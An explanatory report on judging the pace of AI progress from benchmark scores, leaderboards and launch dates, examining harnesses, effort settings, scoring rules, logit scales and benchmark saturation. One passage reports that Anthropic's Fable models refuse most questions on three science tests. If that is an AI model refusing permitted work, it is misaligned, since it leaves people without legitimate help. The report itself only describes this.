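# Measuring the pace of AI progress from benchmark scores, launch dates and leaderboard positions

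## What a claim about the pace of AI progress rests on

The pace of AI progress is the rate at which AI models become able to do more. It can't be measured directly, so people who claim that progress is speeding up, that it has stalled or that one company has caught up with another mostly rely on public records of models' test scores, leaderboard positions and launch dates. These models are mainly large language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text. They answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer without help.

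A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their score on one benchmark, their average over several, or the votes of people who have compared their answers. A benchmark score is evidence of how a model did on those tasks under those conditions, and a vote is evidence of what the voter liked. Neither is necessarily good evidence of general ability, and the same model can rank quite differently on different leaderboards.

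### One model, four rankings

The American developer Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in the autumn of 2026. On the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company calls it Anthropic's most capable generally available model for technical fields. The business news site PYMNTS reported at launch that the model had passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to top the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis computes the index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks covering knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge.

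Arena, the other ranking often cited in such discussions, ranks models by the votes of millions of users in blind comparisons, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium*. It keeps separate boards for different kinds of work. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) published the boards for the week of 23 to 29 November, which placed Fable 5.2 first on two boards and eighth on the general text board.

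| Ranking | Date | Place of Fable 5.2 | Its score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Launch, autumn 2026 | 1st | 65 | Gemini 4 Carbon had led before |
| Arena, web development | 23–29 November 2026 | 1st | 1822 ±15 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2nd: 1820 ±11 |
| Arena, agents (multi-step tasks with tools) | 23–29 November 2026 | 1st | 27.44% ±3 | Claude Opus 5.5, 2nd: 19.12% ±2.07 |
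| Arena, general text | 23–29 November 2026 | 8th | 1502 ±8 | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1st: 1527 ±10 |

Fable 5.2's eighth place is uncertain. Its margin of error overlaps with those of every other model from third place to tenth, so the votes clearly separate it only from the two Google models at the top. Claude Opus 4.6, an older and cheaper Anthropic model, is one point above it in seventh place. Fable 5.2's lead in web development is also uncertain, because it is two points ahead of Opus 5.5 and IT之家 counts differences within the margin of error as ties. The model is well ahead of the next one only on the agents board.

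Even so, the gap between the text board and the others is probably not just noise. The blogger thezvi judged in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and that its advantage appears on difficult, complex or long tasks. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 as the starting point for most everyday work. If people mostly ask everyday questions on a general text board, the advantage of a model built for hard technical work would rarely show there. This explanation of the ranks is plausible but untested. The boards also agree at times. The Decoder reported that on 7 July the earlier Claude Fable 5 led Arena's text, code and agent boards at the same time.

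### What goes into a score

A benchmark score listed under a model's name depends on more than the model. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a guide to the scores in launch announcements, treats a score as a function of four inputs: the model, its settings, the harness and the scoring. It predicts that small changes to each input would rearrange the top five on most benchmarks. This prediction is a bet rather than a measurement, but each input can clearly affect the score.

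The harness is the software around a model during a test. It supplies prompts and tools, handles the model's memory of earlier steps, and limits how many tries or steps the model gets. One Artificial Analysis test of office work allows up to 500 turns per task and provides a tool for running code but no internet access. Another, in which models operate business software, allows up to 50 turns. A model that tends to need many turns to complete a task will do better under the higher limit.

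Reasoning effort is a setting that limits how much computation a model may spend on each answer. Fable 5.1, the predecessor of Fable 5.2, has five effort levels. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested them on 1 September, scores ranged from 58 at the lowest level to 66 at the highest, which used eleven times as much output text as the lowest. That eight-point range is twice the four-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 at full effort. Headline scores usually come from the highest level, but customers may get a lower one by default. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the default for OpenAI's rival model is medium.

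Which model ranks first can depend on the scoring rule, even when the work being scored is the same. Anthropic lists two results for AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects. Fable 5.2 meets a larger share of the itemised requirements than Opus 5.5, 66.1% to 61.2%. Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on a combined rating that also counts the quality of the analysis and presentation.

A benchmark can also become saturated as it ages, meaning that the top models score so near the ceiling that the test no longer separates them. That ceiling may be below 100%. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Lee (2026) explains that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model cannot score much above 93% without cheating. Once models are bunched just under the ceiling, scores can stay flat even while the models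 improve. Evaluators respond by moving to harder tests. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that Artificial Analysis dropped three benchmarks from version 4.0 of its index that AI companies had long cited in their marketing.

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model may recall answers instead of working them out, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new problems. One defence is to keep the questions private, as Artificial Analysis does for some of its tests, including its business software test, which has 657 unpublished tasks. However, outsiders then cannot check the questions for mistakes.

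### Change in capability over change in time

The arithmetic behind a claim about pace is short:

pace = (later score − earlier score) ÷ (later date − earlier date)

Most of the difficulty in calculating a pace of progress is in choosing the numbers. The change in score, for example, can mislead if the tests changed between measurements. On 1 September Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a score of 66, the highest it had measured at that time. It then changed the tests in its index, and on version 5.0 Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* puts the same model at 50. Fable 5.2 later got 65, probably also on version 5. If so, the gain is 15 points, whereas comparing the 65 with the original 66 would suggest that Anthropic's best model got slightly worse over the autumn. The best setting for Fable 5.1 also differs between the versions, from maximum effort on the old index to one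 step below maximum on the new one.

So scores on an index can be compared only if they come from the same version of it. It is harder to say how large a difference of 15 points is. Lee notes that there is no obvious way to compare scores across benchmarks, because one test may plainly be harder than another without anyone being able to say by how much. The scale also affects the shape of a trend, so a steady rise on one scale may not be steady on another. A percentage cannot go above 100, but METR, a research group in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures ability by the length of task a model can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person, and that length can keep doubling. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the capability of the models together.

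A claim about pace also depends on which models are counted. The frontier is the best result that any model had reached by a given date on a stated measure. The measure must be stated because different models lead on different tests. In Anthropic's own table, Fable 5.2 has the best score on most rows, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the best on AutomationBench, the benchmark of business software. Writers also use the word "frontier" more loosely. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) applied it in July to a group of new models, several of them some way behind the leader, and counted the laboratories with a model above 50 on the index. In this looser sense, a model can be at the frontier without improving on the best result. An analyst must also decide whether to count models that a developer has built but not released, and whether to take each model at its best setting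 or its usual one.

The fraction's denominator, time, is also uncertain because a model can have several dates. A developer may announce a model on one day and open access to it on another, and the model may appear on a leaderboard much later. Claude Opus 4.8, at its high-effort setting, first entered Arena's text board in the last week of November, but IT之家 points out that Anthropic had launched the model at the end of May. Dating models by their arrival on that board would put this one six months late.

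The choice of start and end dates also matters, because the best score rises in jumps. Suppose a new best model appears every two months and adds five points each time. The long-run pace is 2.5 points a month. A period that begins just before one launch and ends just after the next includes both jumps, so it shows a gain of ten points in about two months, or five points a month, while a period that begins just after the first launch and ends just before the second shows no gain. This matters little over several years, but claims that progress has recently sped up or slowed down are almost by definition based on short periods.

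### Four different questions

People often speak of the pace of AI as if it were one quantity. At least four questions go under that name, and an answer to one of them is not an answer to the others:

- How good is the best model? This is a level, and it needs only one date.
- How fast is the best model improving? This compares the frontier on two dates, whoever built the leading model on each.
- How fast is one developer improving? This follows the models of a single company, wherever they rank.
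- How far apart are developers? This compares companies, either in points on one date or as a lag, the time between one group's first reaching a level and another's reaching it.

In an invented example, developer A first reaches 40 points on some scale in January and climbs steadily to 50 over the next twelve months, while developer B climbs steadily from 30 to 45. A has the best model throughout, so the frontier moves at ten points a year. B improves at fifteen points a year and halves the gap from ten points to five. The lag in time shrinks by much less, because B reaches 40 eight months after A did and reaches 45 six months after A did. All of these claims are therefore true at once: B is progressing faster than the frontier, it has halved the gap in points, and it is still half a year behind.

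Commentary on Google during 2026 shows the risk of confusing a developer's position or launch rate with its pace of progress. In early September, Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026) reported that the company's best model stood tenth on the Artificial Analysis index and that its flagship Gemini 3.5 Pro, promised for June, had still not appeared. Many in the industry, according to Fortune, were asking whether Google could still catch up. Tenth place is evidence of how far apart developers were on that day. Four launches in 106 days is a rate of shipping products and doesn't measure how much better each one was. Before Gemini 4 came out, SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* went further, declaring that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory and that its odds of regaining the state of the art were zero. It also had other grounds,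 including departures of research staff and the way Google was dividing up its computing power. But Gemini 4 Carbon then led the Artificial Analysis index until Fable 5.2 passed it, and in late November Google held the first three places on Arena's text board. SemiAnalysis may well have been right about Google's position at the time, but its forecast of Google's pace failed within months.

### Who relies on the answers

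Buyers are the most obvious users of these measurements. VentureBeat describes the Artificial Analysis rankings as closely watched by developers and by companies choosing a model. A buyer needs to know how well a model does work like their own, and at what price. The speed of the frontier matters mainly to someone about to sign a long contract. Some people also bet money on the rankings, and *Understanding AI Benchmarks* was written in response to confused comments on prediction markets about benchmark results.

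Developers tie safety measures to what a model can do. Anthropic says it restricts Fable 5.2 in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry because of the model's abilities in those areas, and it sends many of those queries to less capable models. An average score over office work and general knowledge is nearly useless for deciding on such restrictions, which depend on how capable the model is at a few dangerous tasks. Governments also want to know how models perform on these tasks, preferably before the public gets access. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that the outside evaluators that tested Fable 5.2 before its release included METR and the AI Security Institute, a British government body.

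Forecasters rely most on the slope. In April 2026, Lee calculated that if METR's measure kept doubling every six or seven months, models would complete tasks that take people a working week (40 hours) sometime in 2027, and tasks that take a working month in 2028. He also pointed out that the hardest tasks in METR's collection at the time took people about 30 hours, so METR's test could not have confirmed the forecast.

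## How a developer's launch scores are produced

Many of the scores that make up a trend first appear in a table in a developer's launch announcement. The developer chooses the tests, runs many of them itself and decides which other models to include for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of 3 September 2026, is a useful example because its footnotes give a lot of detail about where the numbers came from. Its table has 40 rows and covers six models.

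### The tests and the rivals

A developer can improve its table before running anything, by choosing tests on which the new model does well. OpenAI's table is not especially one-sided. It shows Astra trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 61.2 to 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis index and by 57.2% to 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions. However, the only scores in the announcement's opening paragraph are 98% on a mathematics test, 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a hacking test, and most readers are likely to remember those.

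At least nine of the rows are OpenAI's internal tests, which outsiders can't repeat. Thirteen rows have no score for any other company's model, so they can show progress within OpenAI but not where the frontier is. OpenAI says some of these gaps exist because Anthropic's two Fable models refuse most of the questions in three of the science tests. Google's only entry is Gemini 3.8 Flash, because its promised flagship had still not come out. A lead over Flash is weak evidence of a lead over the best model Google could build.

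The rivals' scores also come from different sources. The benchmark's creators reran Anthropic's models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer. OpenAI reran them itself on a health test. On BenchCAD, a design test, the Claude scores reflect three changes to the test that Anthropic describes in its documentation.

### Which model, at what effort

The model named in a column may not match the product on sale. Claude Fable 5, like Fable 5.2, has filters that pass some requests to a less capable model, in this case Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reported that Artificial Analysis saw this happen in about 8% of tasks. Part of Fable 5's score therefore comes from Opus 4.8, which probably does better than a refusal and worse than an unfiltered Fable 5. OpenAI instead used scores from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards, in two rows of its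 table. It also ran Astra on hacking tests without the usual safeguards, which is a sensible way to find out how dangerous a model could be, but the version it launched refuses to write exploits.

The spread between effort settings can be much wider than the eight points that separated Fable 5.1's settings on the older index. On version 5, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 on its highest setting and 35 on its lowest. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in April that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at medium effort scored the same as Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, for a quarter of the cost. Someone comparing the two models could find a tie or a clear win for GPT-5.5, depending on the settings they picked.

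A developer can also raise its best score by adding a higher effort setting to an otherwise unchanged model. The gain is real for customers, who can buy the extra computation, but it comes from spending more per answer. Each row of OpenAI's table gives "the maximum at any effort", so different rows may come from different settings. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* charts how performance changes with the effort setting, which is more informative because readers can compare models at a similar cost.

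### Two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed, so it rewards learning quickly as well as finishing.

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published two results for Astra on its Semi-Private games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model's best score was 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

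The two harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary from which the model can continue. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a list of its past moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn.

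| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Reasoning effort makes a large difference to the score under the Standard harness and almost none under the Provider Adapter. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting, costing about $17,000 at maximum effort against $26,000 for the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. The 99.9% is the best of six adapter results within about three points of each other, and it came from the third-highest effort setting. The score at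 maximum effort was 98.6%. When results are this close, the highest is probably partly luck, and reporting the best score across all effort settings always selects it.

ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the "apples-to-apples" figure because that harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter is meant to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both results on its leaderboard, with labels.

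OpenAI's launch table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness with two changed settings, but not that the other two models ran without those changes. The Next Web found that the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% had spread widely, including in its own launch coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra still leads Sol by 55 points, compared with 92 in the launch table. Sol would presumably have scored higher with the changed settings too, since they raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% in OpenAI's July experiment.

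The choice of harness has a large effect on any estimate of pace. Claude Opus 5 had set the previous record of 30.2% on 24 July, 41 days before Astra's result. Astra raised the record by 32.5 points on the Standard harness. Using the adapter for Astra alone makes the rise 69.7 points, more than half of which comes from the switch. The 32.5-point figure also compares scores from different effort settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that Opus 5 ran only at high effort because the testing window was short. Astra scored 54.8% at high effort, which reduces the rise to 24.6 points, though the two companies' "high" settings may not use the same amount of computation.

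Astra is probably not the only model that a different harness would help this much. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Opus 5 reached that score with the company's own harness. A vendor's claim about its own product is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with a harness making a large difference.

Other tests seem less sensitive to the harness. A blog post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, criticised the evaluation group METR for testing every model in a generic harness and ignoring Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The post has since been corrected, because METR had tried both and found no significant difference. Commenters were surprised, because other coding tests show large differences between harnesses. One possible reason for METR's result, though only a guess, is that files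 in software work preserve much of what the model has done, while a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to remember nearly everything. Since the harness's effect seems to vary between tests, applying a standard adjustment to every benchmark would be a mistake.

Some scores in OpenAI's table also depend on time limits, turn limits or added instructions. OpenAI lifted a six-hour limit for its own models on one hacking test, though it says this made little difference. On FrontierCode, a coding test, it gave Astra an extra message about writing clean code, similar to the one in Codex. For OpenAI's internal test of recent browser vulnerabilities, the table lists 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for Sol. In a footnote, OpenAI calls the 5.5% an artefact of the test's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% when it hit fewer limits.

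### Tries, graders and partial credit

More attempts raise a model's score if a single success counts as solving the task. A model with a 60% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt will succeed at least once in four attempts 97% of the time, but on all four only 13% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model fails some tasks every time, but the effect is still large. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, Sol's score rose from 55.9% in one attempt to 68.7% within four, and Astra's from 88.0% to 99.2%. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis generally scores the first answer and averages over several runs, which reduces noise without giving the model extra chances.

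Many benchmarks now use a language model as the grader, so changing the grader can change the scores. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported index scores of 61 for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for Sol. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded its grader models on 6 August, and OpenAI's launch table, which uses that later version, lists the same models at 63.1, 62.1 and 60.9. Each score rose by about two points, though the models had not improved. The update also included a new version of one test, which may explain part of the increase, but Artificial Analysis attributed the increase to more robust grading.

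A bigger trap is mixing scores that give partial credit with scores that don't. XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, introduced a benchmark of 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expenses claim from scattered receipts and emails. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, and a program checks an average of 27 points in the finished work. Each task gets a score s between 0 and 1. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests an agent on the benchmark, writes out the two ways of averaging over N tasks:

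Partial = 100 × (sum of all s) ÷ N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with s = 1) ÷ N

An agent that gets 90% of the way through every task scores 90 if partial credit counts and 0 if only finished tasks count, while an agent that finishes half the tasks and makes no progress on the rest scores 50 either way. One score can't be calculated from the other alone, because the difference depends on how the credit is spread across tasks.

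Binary and partial scoring can also rank the same models differently. In *OSWorld 2.0*'s tests with several actions allowed per step, Claude Opus 4.7 is well ahead of GPT-5.5 on the binary score (18.2% to 13.0%) but slightly behind on the partial score (48.9% to 49.5%). *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% binary and 53.3% partial for its largest model, which would put it just above Claude Opus 4.8, the leader in *OSWorld 2.0*, on the binary score (20.6%) and just below it on the partial score (54.8%). Changing the harness can affect one score much more than the other. Letting Opus 4.7 take several actions per step, instead of one, raised its binary score from 13.9% to 18.2% but barely changed its partial score.

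The benchmark paper uses the binary score as its primary measure. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for Astra, which the announcement labels as partial in the table but not in the main text. Someone who compared it with the binary score of 20.6% in the benchmark paper would conclude that the best score had more than tripled between June and September. On partial scores, the rise is from 54.8% to 72.6%. That comparison is also imperfect, because OpenAI used the August release and only the tasks that work without internet access, which make up 82 of the 108 tasks according to *RSIAgent*. The safest comparison is within OpenAI's row, where Opus 5 has 70.2% and Sol has 65.7%.

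### When somebody else runs the test

An independent run doesn't always produce a lower score than the developer's. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 multi-step tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, OpenAI's table gives Astra 57.9%, while Artificial Analysis got 60% in its own run, a difference of one or two tasks. Artificial Analysis tries each task three times, and chance alone could give a score from those 198 attempts a standard error of up to about 3.5 points. The difference is therefore no sign that OpenAI inflated its result. But Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 in OpenAI's table is also only about two points (57.9% to 55.8%), and could easily disappear in another run.

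Larger gaps usually mean that the two parties ran different tests with the same name. OpenAI's table lists Fable 5 at 63.8% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, while The Decoder reported 53.3% from Artificial Analysis, whose current version of the exam allows no tools. Artificial Analysis also runs a private set of AutomationBench tasks and gives zero to any task in which the model breaks a rule while doing it, so its scores may differ from a developer's even if both are correct.

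Launch scores can be partly independent of the developer. Artificial Analysis worked with Anthropic to test Opus 5 before its release, and ARC Prize itself ran the Provider Adapter test that produced the 99.9%. When an outside tester runs the benchmark, the developer can't pick the most flattering run, but it can still choose which of the tester's results to publish.

### Testing what customers use

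OpenAI argued in its July post that a test should match the product. It trains its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations, and ChatGPT and Codex work that way. OpenAI says a harness that discards the reasoning tests the models under a handicap that no customer faces, so it recommends relying on tests that use its production settings. ARC Prize argues instead for a plain harness, because it makes comparisons fairer and weaknesses easier to see.

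OpenAI's argument is a good one for buyers, who pay for the model and its software together, and for anyone who wants to know what people could do with the model now. It holds if the tests use the settings customers get and each rival also runs in its own product. In the ARC-AGI-3 row of OpenAI's table, the rivals did not all run in their own products. Parts of the table also depart from customers' settings, because the scores come from the best effort level while customers get medium by default, and some come from a research environment whose output OpenAI says may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

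The argument is weaker for a trend. Products improve along with models, so a series of product scores measures both kinds of progress. The series can still be useful if every model in it ran in the product available at the time. To measure how fast the models themselves are improving, an analyst needs to hold the harness fixed or rerun the older models in the new one.

### What a launch score must state

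Before a launch score enters a trend, its source should give the following, and each item should either match the other scores in the trend or have a correction for the difference:

- The benchmark's version and the set of tasks. Opus 5 scored 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and 52.6% on version 4.0 in OpenAI's table.
- The exact model, with its safeguards and any second model that answers in its place.
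- The effort setting for that particular score.
- The harness, including tools, memory, added instructions and limits on time or turns.
- The number of tries and how they combine into one score.
- The scoring rule, partial or all-or-nothing, and the grader.
- Who ran the test, and on what date.

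## Why equal score gains are not equal progress

The point difference between two scores is a poor measure of progress, even when both come from the same test, run in the same way. A rise from 89% to 99% usually takes a much larger improvement in the model than a rise from 50% to 60%.

### The S-shaped curve

A weak model solves almost nothing on a hard test, and it can improve a good deal before its score rises. Once it is close to being able to solve the typical question, a small improvement lets it solve many more, and its score rises steeply. Near the top, only the hardest questions are left, so the score flattens again even if models keep improving.

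Epoch AI's data on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, show roughly this shape. The table uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure overall ability.

| Model | Released | Index | Score | Points gained per index point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 1% | – |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 129.1 | 6% | 1.5 |
| o1 (medium effort) | December 2024 | 140.8 | 73% | 5.7 |
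| GPT-5 (high effort) | August 2025 | 149.6 | 91% | 2.0 |

Epoch AI calculates the index partly from these same scores, so the table illustrates the curve but isn't independent evidence for it. GPT-4 also scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. GSM8K was almost too easy for GPT-4 and OTIS Mock AIME was far too hard, so a modest improvement in the model would barely have changed its score on either test.

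The usual formula for the curve is the logistic function, which Epoch AI uses in its index:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model gets half the questions right. The slope, a, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, the curve is steep, and models can go from near zero to near the ceiling with a fairly small gain in capability.

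Solving the formula for capability gives the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a(C − D)

The logit is zero at 50%, negative below that and positive above it. If the formula is right, equal gains in logits on one test are equal gains in capability. A rise from 50% to 60% is 0.4 logits, and a rise from 89% to 99% is 2.5, about six times as much. Logits from different tests are not directly comparable because each test has its own slope, so comparing them requires estimating all the tests and models together.

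Guessing inflates low scores on multiple-choice tests. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, offers four answers to each question, so a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 28%, only slightly above chance. Unless the analyst first corrects that score for guessing, taking its logit amounts to assuming that the model knew the answers to 28% of the questions.

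The formula is also only an approximation. Converting the OTIS Mock AIME scores to logits gives 0.54, 0.32 and 0.15 logits per index point for the three steps in the table. A perfect fit would give the same number each time. Rounding explains some of the variation, since GPT-4's 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. Epoch AI also warns that individual models can score above or below what the index predicts. Logits are a better scale than percentage points near the floor and ceiling, but they are still estimates of capability based on an assumed curve.

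### From 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 量子位, professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. Each problem condenses the result of several weeks of research into a question that a computer can check, and an answer earns either one point or nothing.

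| Date | Best score | Logit | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | about 5% | −2.9 | Original, 50 problems |
| May 2026 | 48% | −0.1 | Original, 50 problems |
| September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 | Corrected, 43 problems |

The best score rose by 43 points (about 2.9 logits) in the first ten months and by about 50 points (about 3.8 logits) in the next four. The monthly pace went from 4.3 to 12.4 points, or from 0.29 to 0.95 logits, so progress seems to have sped up about threefold on either scale.

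The scales diverge more over shorter periods. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5, released in June, at 87.8%. Astra's 97.6% is only ten points higher, but that is a gain of 1.7 logits, or 60% of the gain in the first ten months. Someone reading the percentages could easily conclude that progress slowed over the summer because little room was left for it.

The comparison across all three dates is only illustrative, because the last score comes from a corrected version of the problem set. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the corrected set and noted that scores on it were higher across the board. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* put GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the corrected set. The record on the original set was 48% in May, even though GPT-5.5 had been available since April. A large part of the 50-point rise therefore probably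 came from correcting the test.

The systems differ too. The 48% score came from Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, which coordinates AI agents on a research problem, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% by itself, according to the secondary source AgentWiki. For single models, Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and the later *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. The test harness also changed. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models process ten times as much text per problem because more and more of them were reaching the limit, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

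### What one problem is worth

Logits magnify noise near the ceiling. On a benchmark of 43 problems, a model that goes from 21 solved to 22 gains about 0.09 logits, while one that goes from 41 to 42 gains about 0.7, nearly eight times as much. If a model solves all 43, its logit is infinite, so an analyst has to leave out perfect scores or adjust them by some convention.

Two of the 43 problems are public, and scores normally use only the 41 private ones, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Astra's 97.6% fits 40 right answers out of 41. The standard error of a logit is roughly 1 ÷ √(np(1 − p)) for n problems. That is about 1.0 for Astra's score and 0.3 for a model near 50%. So Astra's logit of 3.7 could easily be 2.7, and the difference between the gains of 2.9 and 3.8 is within the noise.

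量子位 gives Fable 5 90.2% on the corrected set, while OpenAI's table has 87.8%. Those figures fit 37 and 36 problems solved out of 41, a difference of one problem. The problems a model solves can also vary from run to run even when its score does not. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on the original set that each solved six problems, for a combined total of eight different problems.

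### How long tests last

Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that benchmarks saturate within one to three years, and some prominent recent ones have lasted less than two. The scores in the table come from OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra, except for ARC Prize's 62.7%.

| Benchmark | Launched | What happened | Months since launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | August 2024 | OpenAI judged in February 2026 that it no longer measured coding ability | 18 |
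| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | January 2025 | Best score 65.0% with tools, September 2026 | 20 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | March 2025 | Five models between 89.2% and 95.0%, September 2026 | 18 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) | March 2026 | Best score 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, September 2026 | 6 |

These are famous tests that developers compete on, so they may not be typical. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam can still rise, although faulty questions could put its real ceiling below 100%. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% at launch to 62.7% on the standard harness in under six months. No single one of these tests can provide a trend over several years.

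The most systematic evidence comes from *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study for the International Conference on Machine Learning. The 60 text-only tests it covers came from 61 reports that AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and from other widely cited benchmarks. For each test, 23 researchers recorded its age, its size, how it was built and other properties.

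For each test, they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and asked whether the gap was large relative to the noise:

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ standard error of the difference

saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is close to 1 when the top five models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are clearly apart. It was at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high, for 29 of the 60 tests, and at least 0.9 for 14 of those.

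The count of 29 saturated tests depends heavily on how the index accounts for noise. The index uses the square root of the number of questions, rather than the number itself, so that a few huge tests don't dominate. Suppose the best model scores 80% on a 100-question test and the fifth best scores 70%. The index is then 0.76, or "high". Using the full number of questions would make it 0.07, or "low". When this change was made across the whole sample, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same one of five categories, though the order of the tests remained similar. The finding that some tests are more saturated than others is therefore much firmer than the finding that nearly half are saturated.

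The index also doesn't measure whether the scores are high. Akhtar and colleagues define saturation as a tie among top models near the test's ceiling, and stagnation as a tie at a lower level. But they use the best observed score in place of the ceiling, so five models tied at 40% would count as saturating the test.

FrontierMath Tier 4 shows the opposite disagreement. 量子位 reports that Epoch AI declared it saturated in September, after Astra solved the last problem that no model had solved. The five models in OpenAI's table range from 73.2% to 97.6%, which gives an index of about 0.18, or "low". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the test can still separate the weaker models from one another but has almost no room left to measure further gains by the strongest ones.

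Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation in the study. Among tests less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, but this difference was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. More questions reduce noise, which lowers the index for the same gap in scores. Tests that experts wrote were less saturated than others of a similar age.

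Keeping the questions private made no measurable difference, but only eight of the 60 tests were private, so a moderate benefit could have gone unnoticed. The result is not surprising, because models can get better at a test even if secrecy stops them from memorising it.

### Faulty questions

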